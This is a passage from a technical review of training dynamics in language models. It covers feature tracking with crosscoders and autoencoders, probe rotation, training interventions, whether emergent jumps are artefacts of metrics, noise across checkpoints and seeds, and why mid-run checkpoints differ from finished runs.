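| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
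| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The features for word endings fade, and features for broader classes replace them. The features in the last two rows gain most of their influence after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy has already levelled off. By 286 billion tokens, the model is about as accurate but relies partly on different features. Most of the hundred most influential features matter at both points, but others matter almost entirely at one.

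The shares don't show an effect's sign or size. A feature with effects of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 has the same shares as one with effects of −0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, although the second feature at first pushes the model towards the wrong verb. A feature with a small effect could also have a share of 0.99. Bayazit and colleagues limit the problem with size by labelling only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

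Bayazit and colleagues' evidence for merging comes from BLOOM, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens, BLOOM had a feature for main verbs in English only. Its shares at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens were 0.78, 0.14 and 0.07. Later checkpoints relied more on features that several languages shared. They describe this as language-specific features merging into cross-lingual ones. The crosscoder shows some features fading and others growing, which is weaker evidence of merging than seeing two features become one. Some features were also shared early. One for relative pronouns such as "that" and "que" covered five languages and mattered about equally at all three checkpoints.

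### Features that turn as they form

Ge and colleagues applied a single crosscoder to 32 Pythia checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. They used the middle layers of the models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and their largest dictionary had 98,304 features.

Most features fell into two groups. Some were present in the untrained network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later times. Once formed, most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, so "around step 1,000" covers a fairly wide interval. Step 1,000 falls within the period when agreement accuracy rises in Bayazit and colleagues' study.

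A feature's direction also changed sharply at step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to its earlier direction. It then turned more slowly, and its final direction still resembled the one it had just after that step. The same turning point appeared in two other training runs of the 160-million-parameter model and in a GPT-2 model.

The training loss had already fallen steeply by then, close to the lowest a model can reach using only the frequencies of words and neighbouring word pairs. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model needed the new features to reduce the loss further. But using probes, He and colleagues could already decode subject number from Pythia's last hidden states at step 512, so a distinction can be decodable before a crosscoder finds a strong feature for it.

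Ge and colleagues also traced subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different times. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few tens of features disrupted the model's choice of verb, while keeping only those features restored it. Random features had far less effect. The method worked less well on the harder task of identifying who receives a drink from John. Removing the top features damaged performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

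Xu and colleagues follow features by training a sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint instead of using a crosscoder. Each autoencoder after the first starts from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder. In their example, the first needed 300 million tokens and later ones needed at most 15 million. Each feature keeps its number across checkpoints, so they can read the examples that activate it most strongly at each one.

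During training, a feature may keep its meaning, shift to another meaning, or start as noise and come to respond to a coherent group of examples. One feature at first responded to every use of "firm", including "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, the examples that activated it most strongly were all about companies. A probe for the word "firm" might score well at both the early and final checkpoints and miss this change.

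To date the formation of a feature, Xu and colleagues take the 25 tokens in context that activate it most at the final checkpoint. They then compare the average similarity of those tokens' hidden states with the average for random tokens:

$$M_i(t)=\overline{\mathrm{sim}}_{\text{top 25}}(t)-\overline{\mathrm{sim}}_{\text{random}}(t)$$

As expected, *M* starts high for token-level features and rises gradually for concept-level ones. Because the examples come from the end of training, *M* cannot track features that formed and disappeared before then.

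Xu and colleagues also found that a feature's direction often keeps turning after its meaning has settled. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' results.

### What a dictionary can miss or invent

A crosscoder can make one lasting feature look like several short-lived ones. Ge and colleagues found three features that respond to long passages with repeated text, each present during a different part of training. From step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was active at each checkpoint, but larger dictionaries divided training among more such features, so the number of apparent replacements depended on the dictionary size the researchers chose. Such splitting was rare and mostly affected features that are active very often. Still, the preposition feature in Bayazit and colleagues' table may be new to the model or only new to the dictionary. Repeating the analysis with a smaller dictionary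 and searching earlier checkpoints for a feature with similar examples would help show which.

A crosscoder can also make the opposite error, where a feature seems to be present from the start but actually formed later. This can happen because a crosscoder computes each activation from all the checkpoints together. Suppose the last checkpoint recognises plural subjects, while the first only distinguishes words that end in "s". The crosscoder can detect plural subjects from the last checkpoint and still give the feature a direction at the first, because texts with plural subjects contain more words ending in "s".

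Ge and colleagues tested whether the length of a direction is a fair measure of a feature's presence. For each feature in a small crosscoder, they trained a linear probe at every checkpoint to predict when the feature was active. Longer directions were associated with lower probe error, with an average correlation of −0.87. This makes the lengths more trustworthy, but the probe could have relied on the same word endings as the crosscoder.

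Lengths, like fragility, depend on the size of the hidden states. Ge and colleagues rescale the hidden states at every checkpoint to the same average size. In their GPT-2 model, information about word position dominates the hidden states early in training. Rescaling makes the features for words look weak at first, so part of their later growth comes from the rescaling.

Xu and colleagues' method rests on the idea that hidden states change little from one step to the next. They prove that if the weights' effect on the hidden state has a limit *L*, the gradient a limit *G* and the learning rate is η, one step of simple gradient descent moves the hidden state by at most about

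$$\eta LG$$

Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes the limit 1,000 times as large, so it gives little assurance that a numbered feature remains the same feature. As a check, the team also trained the autoencoders in reverse, from the last checkpoint to the first, and found the same overall pattern. In one GPT-2 model, unrelated hidden states briefly became almost identical early in training. The random similarity in *M* then approached 1, so *M* fell to nearly zero for every feature and tracking became unreliable.

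The dictionary doesn't capture all the information in the hidden states. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced those states with versions rebuilt from the dictionary, the next-word loss rose by less than 0.2 in most cases, but by around 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. They also found early features harder to interpret, so the shift from obscure to meaningful features could partly reflect which features people can name.

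### Movement under a flat curve

Probes can also reveal movement if researchers compare their weights as well as their scores. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues did this for the nine tasks they tracked through BERT pretraining, using models from five random starts. The weights of a linear probe span a subspace, which is a line for one direction and a plane for two. If the columns of *Q_A* and *Q_B* are perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces, the angles between the subspaces are

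$$\theta=\arccos\big(\text{singular values of }Q_A^{\top}Q_B\big)$$

The angle between two directions *u* and *v* is the arccosine of |*u · v*|. At 0° the probes use the same direction, and at 90° they use unrelated ones.

Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when scores rose fastest, the subspaces turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training they still turned by 5° to 20°, even on tasks whose scores had long been flat. The probe for parts of speech also needed fewer and fewer bits after its score had levelled off, so the change was making the information easier to extract. Some of the measured rotation may come from refitting the probe at each checkpoint. Training two probes on the same checkpoint from different random starts would show how much.

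The subspaces for related tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and grammatical links, already overlapped in the untrained model. The overlap was greatest between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and weaker at the end of training. Up to about step 500,000, the information for different tasks also spread out across the layers. Topic moved towards the lower layers, grammar towards the middle, and sentiment and inference between sentences towards the higher ones. The best layer for classifying sentiment at step 10,000 may therefore not be the best at the end.

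Runs from different random starts reached similar scores and used similar layers, but their subspaces were more than 80° apart. Knowing the direction for sentiment in one run is therefore almost no help in predicting the direction in another.

Wang and colleagues looked for a sign that word prediction is still acting on a feature after the probe's score has flattened. They calculated how the loss changes with the hidden state, which gives a gradient vector *g*, and measured the share of its squared length that lies in a probe's subspace *U*:

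$$\pi=\frac{\sum\lVert U^{\top}g\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

In a space of *d* dimensions, a random subspace with *k* directions captures a share of *k/d* on average. The measure they call Concept Energy compares π with this share and subtracts the result for a probe trained on random labels:

$$\mathrm{CE}=\log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{k/d}-\log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{control}}}{k/d}$$

A value of 1 means the real feature's subspace captures twice the share that the control's does. For 12 properties of words and sentences in two Pythia models, about 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some rose again while the probe's score stayed flat. So next-word prediction can remain sensitive to a feature long after a probe can decode it.

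Wang and colleagues also report that the energy usually peaks before decodability rises fastest. In the 410-million-parameter model, this held for 11 of 12 properties when they used the first clear peak, but for only four when they used the point at which half the total energy had accumulated. They caution that the measure describes gradients and doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

A flat or falling curve can also result from probing only one layer. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, retrained XLM-R, a model that predicts masked words in 100 languages, and saved 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million steps. Probes on the last layer could detect most grammatical distinctions early in training, but their accuracy later fell for many languages, even though the model's word prediction kept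 improving in every language.

Lower layers had often kept the information or were still improving. On average, the best inner layer beat the last one by 7.6 points at naming the grammatical link between two words and by 2.9 points at inference between sentences. Blevins and colleagues summarise the movement by averaging the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's accuracy *a*:

$$\bar\ell=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,a_\ell}{\sum_\ell a_\ell}$$

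The average layer number, weighted by each layer's accuracy, fell by up to 2.79 for grammatical links and 2.49 for inference. This average can fall even if no lower layer improves. For example, if three layers have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, from lowest to highest, the average is 2.10. If only the top layer's accuracy changes, dropping to 50%, the average falls to 1.94. The results for individual layers are therefore better evidence that lower layers took over from higher ones.

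Inference moved to lower layers in XLM-R but to higher layers in Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' BERT models, so neither direction is a safe assumption for a new model. The two studies differ in languages, training text and method. One trained a probe for each layer, while the other trained a single probe that weighted all the layers.

### Changing the training run

All these studies observe training without changing it. If features for plural nouns form before agreement accuracy rises, they may have made the rise possible, or a third change may have produced both, since most things in a model improve during training. Removing the features from a checkpoint shows whether that checkpoint relies on them, but not whether the model needed them to learn agreement. The model might have used them while learning and later stopped, or it might have been able to learn agreement another way.

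Researchers can test this by training two models that differ only in the suspected cause:

$$\text{effect}=S(\text{changed training})-S(\text{ordinary training})$$

*S* is the later score. General improvement with training cannot explain the difference if the starting weights, number of steps and rest of the text are the same.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with attention in BERT. In an ordinary run, some parts of the attention mechanism come to link each word with the words it is grammatically related to, and grammatical ability follows. The team added a term to the training loss that depends on this attention. In outline, with *a_ij* for the attention between two related words, it is

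$$L=L_{\text{word prediction}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{related}}a_{ij}$$

A positive λ suppresses the pattern, and a negative one promotes it. Suppressing the pattern impaired the model's grammatical ability, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the ability needs the pattern to develop. Suppressing it only briefly before letting it form produced a better model than ordinary training did, from which they infer that the pattern competes with other useful ones. The ordinary training curves could not have established either result, because they show only that attention and grammar improve one after the other.

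However, the penalty may have other effects, because it makes information harder to pass between related words, whatever the model would have used it for. A comparison run with an equal penalty on attention between unrelated words would show how much of the damage is specific to grammar.

Changing the training text is another way to intervene. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) resumed training Pythia and OLMo 2 checkpoints and mixed in facts about eight invented things with names such as "ruper". These form a family tree with three levels of branching, and things on the same branch share properties. The text never describes the tree, so a model can infer it only from the shared properties. For 5,000 steps, four of the 32 sequences in each batch contained these facts, which made up 2–4% of the tokens.

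One extra property, *P*, appeared with a single thing and never with its closest relative, *E*. Other properties, *C_i*, appeared with more distant things. The test was whether the model now considered *P* more likely for *E* than the distant properties:

$$\text{advantage}=\log p(P\mid E)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(C_i\mid E)$$

The advantage became clearly positive, but it disappeared in a control run without the shared properties. Every name and property is invented and the pairings are balanced, so earlier knowledge and frequency are unlikely explanations. The shared properties in the text must have caused the model to generalise along the tree. The effect also faded after the planted facts stopped, so maintaining it required continued evidence.

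Training on the planted facts also reorganised the models' hidden states. Before this training, a clustering method did not recover the tree from the hidden states of either model. Afterwards, it recovered the whole tree from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and nearly all of it from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. This does not show that the reorganisation produced the generalisation, since the training text could have caused both. To test this, researchers would have to move one thing's hidden state towards another branch and see whether the model's predictions about that thing's properties change to match the new branch.

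Sobotka and colleagues also introduced the same facts at different points in pretraining. Later checkpoints generally acquired a larger advantage, which suggests that earlier training on unrelated text prepares a model to learn new categories. Another possible explanation is that later starts have smaller weight updates, because the resumed runs take their learning rates from the original checkpoints. In the same study, larger models memorised the individual facts faster and generalised less. If smaller updates slow memorisation, they could increase the advantage by themselves. Giving every starting checkpoint the same learning rate would separate the two explanations.

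## Is a sudden rise in the curve a sudden change in the model?

A sudden rise in accuracy can come from a steady change in the model. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, so it can stay flat while the correct answer's score catches up with the others, then jump when it passes them. Some internal changes are fast on any scale, but researchers need continuous measures, closely spaced checkpoints and repeated runs to identify them.

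### How strict scoring creates jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about model size. Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger models of the same family suddenly have. Suppose that the probability *p* of getting one token right rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer has *L* tokens and only a perfect answer counts, then roughly

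$$\text{accuracy}\approx p^{L},\qquad \text{wrong tokens per answer}\approx L(1-p)$$

With five tokens, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. The average number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers. When they kept the strict measure but added test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, so the original tests had been too short to distinguish low accuracy from none. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had listed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

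They claim only that some reported cases of emergence came from the analysis, not that real emergence is impossible. Their search for jumps could also miss real ones, because its score divides the total rise by the median step between models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The result is 85/10, or 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence despite the final jump of 70 points.

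The same argument applies to checkpoints, with training time in place of model size. In classification, answer length matters little because most labels are one token long. The jumps come instead from taking the label with the higher score as the model's answer.

### A steady signal behind a label preference

Suppose a model classifies film reviews by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". Let *d* be the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative":

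$$d=\begin{cases}b+s+0.2z & \text{for a favourable review}\\ b-s+0.2z & \text{for an unfavourable one}\end{cases}$$

Here *s* is the signal, which measures how well the model separates the two kinds of review. The model's general preference for "positive" is *b* = 1, and *z* is normally distributed random variation between reviews. The model chooses "positive" whenever *d* is above zero. On a balanced test set,

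$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{s+b}{0.2}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-b}{0.2}\right)\right]$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, ignores the preference. It is the probability that a random favourable review gets a higher *d* than a random unfavourable one. Because *b* raises both equally, it cancels out:

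$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2s}{0.2\sqrt2}\right)$$

A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right label, counting only the two label words. Lower is better. If *s* grows by 0.1 every 1,000 steps, the three measures develop like this:

| Step | Signal *s* | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.30 |
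| 2,000 | 0.2 | 50 | 92 | 0.27 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 50.3 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 8,000 | 0.8 | 58 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 75 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 12,000 | 1.2 | 92 | 100 | 0.11 |

With a 70% threshold, the onset is at about step 9,500 by accuracy and step 740 by AUC. AUC also rises steeply, covering most of its range in the first 2,000 steps, after which it can't measure further progress. The Brier score tracks the steady growth most closely.

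A change in the label preference alone can also produce a jump. If *s* stays at 0.5 and *b* falls from 1 to 0.2, accuracy rises from 50.3% to 96.6%, even though the model separates the reviews no better. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the cut-off for *d* on validation data instead of fixing it at zero. With a cut-off of 1, accuracy in the example would already be 84% at step 2,000.

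No matter how strong the preference is, it can't push accuracy below 50% on a balanced test unless *s* is negative. So a score clearly below chance means the model has learned something that points to the wrong answer.

### Changes that remain abrupt

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice benchmarks, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three began to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. A steady signal hidden by a label preference would have improved the Brier score from the start, so it can't explain this result. But the loss falls more and more slowly during training, so a change that looks sudden when plotted against loss could still take many steps. The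 three metrics also measure only the model's outputs, and its hidden states may have changed earlier.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that whether a model has an ability can depend on chance. They trained small models on addition, with hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. A curve that plots one run per size jumps when neighbouring points come from different groups, even if the share of successful runs grows gradually with size.

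The two groups remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss. The team also reset the last attention layer and readout of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained it further with 80 seeds, and found a similar split. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, one group failed to learn the answer format and scored near zero on MMLU, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing.

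These experiments compare model sizes and data mixtures, not checkpoints, but averaging can hide jumps in checkpoint curves too. If ten runs each jump from 50% to 90% at a different training step, their average rises by only four points at each jump. Averaging over examples has the same effect within one run. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the loss into curves for individual examples and finds many abrupt improvements that don't show in the smooth total loss. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the model changes smoothly.

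Internal measures can also change abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism and therefore uses continuous internal measures, yet still reports discontinuous behaviour. But an ability can also appear suddenly while its mechanism develops gradually, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes.

### When checkpoints are too far apart

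If a model scores 50% at the step 2,000 checkpoint and 90% at the next one, at step 3,000, the rise may have taken 900 steps or five. The curve looks the same either way. Chen and colleagues raise this problem in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, where BERT seemed to make several breakthroughs at once during a period with few checkpoints.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found Pythia's checkpoints too sparse for their study. Their prompts have the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model is correct if it prefers "Mary", the name that occurs once. They balanced the names and their order so that a preference for one name or position couldn't push accuracy below 50%. Yet the 160-million-parameter model's accuracy fell from near chance to 31.7% at step 2,000, then recovered and eventually reached nearly 100%. Its loss on ordinary text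 kept falling during this period.

The dip also appears in the log-probabilities, so it isn't a product of the accuracy metric. At step 2,000, the log-probability of the right name was on average 0.75 below that of the wrong one. Accuracy also fell below chance, to an average of 27.7%, in all nine PolyPythias runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested. They traced the errors partly to attention heads (separate units of a layer's attention mechanism) that copy the repeated name. Another head later suppresses that name, but it was barely active at step 2,000. When they put this head's final weights into the step-2,000 model, accuracy rose to 68.7%.

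Two measures of the suppressing head give different impressions of how suddenly it developed:

| Step | Attention to the name's second mention | Direct effect on the repeated name's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.22 |

The attention was almost complete by step 3,000, but the effect had reached only about a fifth of its final size. Attention can't exceed 1, so its curve has to level off. Log-odds have no such limit, and on that scale the change is still concentrated early, with about 6.5 units in those 1,000 steps and 0.9 in the remaining 140,000. The head did learn quickly which tokens to attend to, but its output kept strengthening for much longer.

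A probe could easily have missed all this. *Detection Without Suppression*, which covers the same dip, reports that a linear probe could detect the repetition with 99% accuracy while the model was answering wrongly. A probe on the untrained model already reached about 89%.

In the public run, accuracy was lower at step 2,000 than at steps 1,000 and 3,000, so if there was a single dip, its lowest point could have been anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000. To locate it more precisely, Dahiya and Blondin retrained the model for 10,000 steps. The model card for *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) lists checkpoints every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000 and every 200 steps after that. In the retrained run, accuracy was lowest at step 2,850.

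The public run may not have reached its lowest point at step 2,850 as well. The suppressing head was already active in that run by step 3,000, which suggests an earlier recovery. The two runs' losses also differed by 0.287 at step 1,000, although they stayed within 0.056 of each other from step 2,000. The 850-step gap between the two dates therefore includes both the error from sparse checkpoints and a difference between the runs.

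The horizontal axis also affects how sudden a change looks. These are the shares of the axis that two periods of a Pythia run take up, with the logarithmic axis starting at step 1:

| Period | Linear axis (%) | Logarithmic axis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1,000 to 10,000 | 6 | 19 |
| Steps 70,000 to 143,000 | 51 | 6 |

A linear axis shows the change per step, so a rise during the first period looks abrupt and a rise during the second looks gradual. A logarithmic axis shows the change each time training time doubles, so the reverse is true. Plotting the curve on both axes, with a mark at every checkpoint, makes it easier to see which parts of its shape depend on the axis.

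### Noise between checkpoints

Scores fluctuate even after a curve has levelled off. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measure this with the scores *m_i* of a run's last *n* checkpoints and their mean, *m̄*:

$$\text{noise}=\frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-\bar m)^2}$$

The accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a school science benchmark, varied by 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints of training. The team also trained 20 models of this size, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints were also noisy between these runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A single run can therefore help identify unreliable benchmarks. But the correlation doesn't mean that noise between checkpoints is as large as noise between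 runs, so checkpoints can't replace repeated runs.

A larger test set doesn't always help. Heineman and colleagues found that BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, has little statistical variability but a lot of noise between checkpoints. A shifting label preference could cause this, though they don't test that explanation. In the film-review example, with *s* = 1, moving *b* from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers accuracy from 85% to 65%.

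Replacing accuracy with the negative log-probability of the correct answer, divided by its length in bytes, can reduce noise. On ARC Challenge, this change raised the ratio of the spread between models to the noise from 6.6 to 44.8. For classification with fixed label words, however, this measure can mislead. If a model learns that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", both words become more likely and the score improves, even if the model can't tell positive reviews from negative ones. Using the difference *d* between the two words' log-probabilities avoids this problem.

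Which of two models scores higher on a grammar benchmark can depend on the checkpoint tested. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, September 2026) compared models with and without 500 preliminary steps of training on bracket sequences, across 12 combinations of model size and training text. In half the combinations, the version that scored higher on the grammar benchmark BLiMP at step 10,000 scored lower on average over six checkpoints. In one, the version with bracket training was 2.9 points ahead at step 10,000 but 0.3 points behind on average, and it led at only two of the six checkpoints. The difference in average score on ten other benchmarks never changed sign.

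Most of the variation came from BLiMP's semantic tests, where the difference between versions had an average standard deviation of 5.7 points, compared with 1.5 for word forms and 0.9 for syntax. A jump in the overall score could therefore come from a few unstable subtests. Yamaguchi and colleagues average over checkpoints to reduce the noise. This works well where the curve is flat, but it blurs the start of a rise because it mixes scores from before and after it.

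### What changes with the random seed

The general shape of Pythia's curves is stable across seeds. *PolyPythias* reports that accuracy starts to improve around step 1,000, and that probe scores on seven language tasks rise until about step 10,000 and then mostly level off. The probe curves have an average correlation of 0.99 across model sizes. The timing for accuracy is approximate because the checkpoints tested in this range were at steps 512, 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000.

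Individual answers are much less stable. The study measures agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Agreement between runs, measured by κ, peaks at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then falls to about 0.5 and stays there. With four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5% of the questions. The study suggests that early agreement is high because all the models start with the same wrong default answer. The overall curve may therefore be reproducible even though the step at which a model learns a particular item is not.

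Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters. They had sudden spikes in the loss and drops in accuracy. The study also used a statistical model to divide each run into phases, based on properties of the weights. The dates of the first two transitions, with standard deviations across seeds, show how much the timing can vary:

| Parameters | First transition (step) | Second transition (step) |
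|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 |
| 410 million, without the two outliers | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 |

The standard deviation of zero means every 160-million-parameter run changed phase at the same saved checkpoint, though the actual transitions could still be up to 1,000 steps apart. For the first transition in the largest model, the standard deviation is greater than the mean. Transition steps can't be negative, so at least one run must have changed phase much later than the rest. A list of the individual transition steps would be more informative here than a mean and standard deviation.

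### Putting a range on an onset

An error in the score matters more where the curve is shallow. If the score has an error of δ*s* and the curve rises at a rate of d*s*/d*t*, the error in the onset is roughly

$$\delta t\approx\frac{\delta s}{ds/dt}$$

In the two invented tasks used earlier to compare definitions of onset, the same error in accuracy corresponds to very different numbers of steps. Task A's accuracy rises from 62% to 78% between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so an error of 2.5 points moves its onset by about 160 steps. Task B's accuracy rises from 59% to 60% between steps 8,000 and 16,000, so the same error corresponds to 20,000 steps, which is longer than the whole curve.

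Saving more checkpoints narrows the gaps between them, but it also makes noise more likely to push the score over the threshold too early. Fitting a smooth curve to the scores before applying the threshold, or requiring several checkpoints in a row to pass it, reduces this bias.

For a single run, researchers can estimate the range by resampling:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement. Keep sentence pairs together, and use the same draw at every checkpoint. If many items share a template, draw the templates first and then items within each, as Dahiya and Blondin do for their intervals.
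2. Fit a smooth curve to the new scores. Add random errors about as large as the measured scores' deviations from such a curve, to represent noise between checkpoints.
3. Find the onset, using the rule chosen in advance. For a probe, also vary the training split and the probe's random seed.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the onsets. Extend its start to the previous checkpoint, because the score may have crossed the threshold at any time since then.

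For example, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the onset might be at step 2,000 in 120 repetitions, at step 3,000 in 800, and at step 4,000 in 80. The reported onset would then be "after step 1,000 and by step 4,000".

This range applies only to the run tested. To estimate when another run would learn the feature, researchers have to repeat the analysis on models trained with other seeds. If the runs differ only by chance, the probability that a new run's onset falls between the earliest and latest onsets of *n* earlier runs is about (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). That is 50% with three runs and 82% with the ten that PolyPythias provides at each model size. To find out which of two features a model learns first, researchers should compare their onsets within each run, since both may appear late in a run that learns slowly.

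## Is an intermediate checkpoint the same as a model trained for less time?

An intermediate checkpoint is usually not the same as a model trained for less time. A checkpoint taken 40 billion tokens into a longer run tends to perform worse than a model trained for only 40 billion tokens in total, because only the shorter run has gone through the final phase of training, when the weight updates shrink. The gap can be small on simple language tasks and large on mathematics problems.

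### How the learning rate changes during a run

Runs usually start with a warm-up, in which the learning rate η climbs from near zero to its peak. With cosine decay, it then falls along half a cosine wave to a minimum, often a tenth of the peak. If the warm-up ends at step *t_w* and the run at step *T*, the rate after warm-up is

$$\eta(t)=\eta_{\min}+\frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi(t-t_w)}{T-t_w}\right)$$

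The main alternative holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase, which starts at step *t_d*:

$$\eta(t)=\eta_{\max}\ \text{ for } t_w<t\le t_d,\qquad \eta(t)=\eta_{\max}\,\frac{T-t}{T-t_d}\ \text{ for } t>t_d$$

Cosine decay requires engineers to fix the length of the run in advance, whereas with a constant learning rate they can start the final decay whenever they like.

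A simple model shows why the decay helps. Take a single weight θ with loss *a*θ²/2, where *a* is the curvature, and add the random noise from batch sampling, with variance *s*², to every gradient. The weight never settles at the minimum. It scatters around it, and for small η its average loss stays above the minimum by about

$$\frac{\eta s^2}{4}$$

Cutting η to a tenth removes nine-tenths of this excess, so a finished run has lost most of it, while a checkpoint from before the decay still has it. Real networks seem to behave similarly. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that the loss drops sharply when the decay begins. The loss also drops smoothly along the straight line from the weights before the decay to the weights after it, as if the model were moving to the bottom of a valley it was already in.

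*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a cosine schedule much longer than the training run produces a worse model. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) attributes this to incomplete learning rate decay. The same applies to a checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run, because its schedule extends well past the step at which it was saved.

### Checkpoints against finished runs

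Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) made this comparison directly in *EvoLM*, using models with 1 billion parameters. They trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each with a complete cosine schedule, and took checkpoints at 20 billion and 40 billion tokens from a 160-billion-token run. They measured average accuracy on six language benchmarks, then fine-tuned all four models on 100,000 mathematics examples and tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. When a model gets 16 attempts at a problem, the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. All scores are percentages.

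| Model | Language tasks | Level 1, one attempt | Level 1, 16 attempts | Level 2, one attempt | Level 2, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished run, 20 billion | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| Checkpoint, 20 billion | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| Finished run, 40 billion | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| Checkpoint, 40 billion | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

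The finished runs score higher in all ten comparisons, though some of the margins are tiny. Level 1 has 437 test problems, so scores of 2.75% and 2.52% differ by one correct answer, 12 against 11. The results with 16 attempts are more convincing, with 78 problems solved against 50 at 20 billion tokens. Each row comes from a single pretraining run, and the table has no error bars.

The learning-rate schedule makes the 20-billion checkpoint an especially poor stand-in. Warm-up takes the first tenth of each run, which is 16 billion tokens in the long one, so most of the training before this checkpoint was warm-up. By the cosine formula, the learning rate was still above 99% of its peak at 20 billion tokens and about 94% at 40 billion, while the finished runs ended at 10% of the peak.

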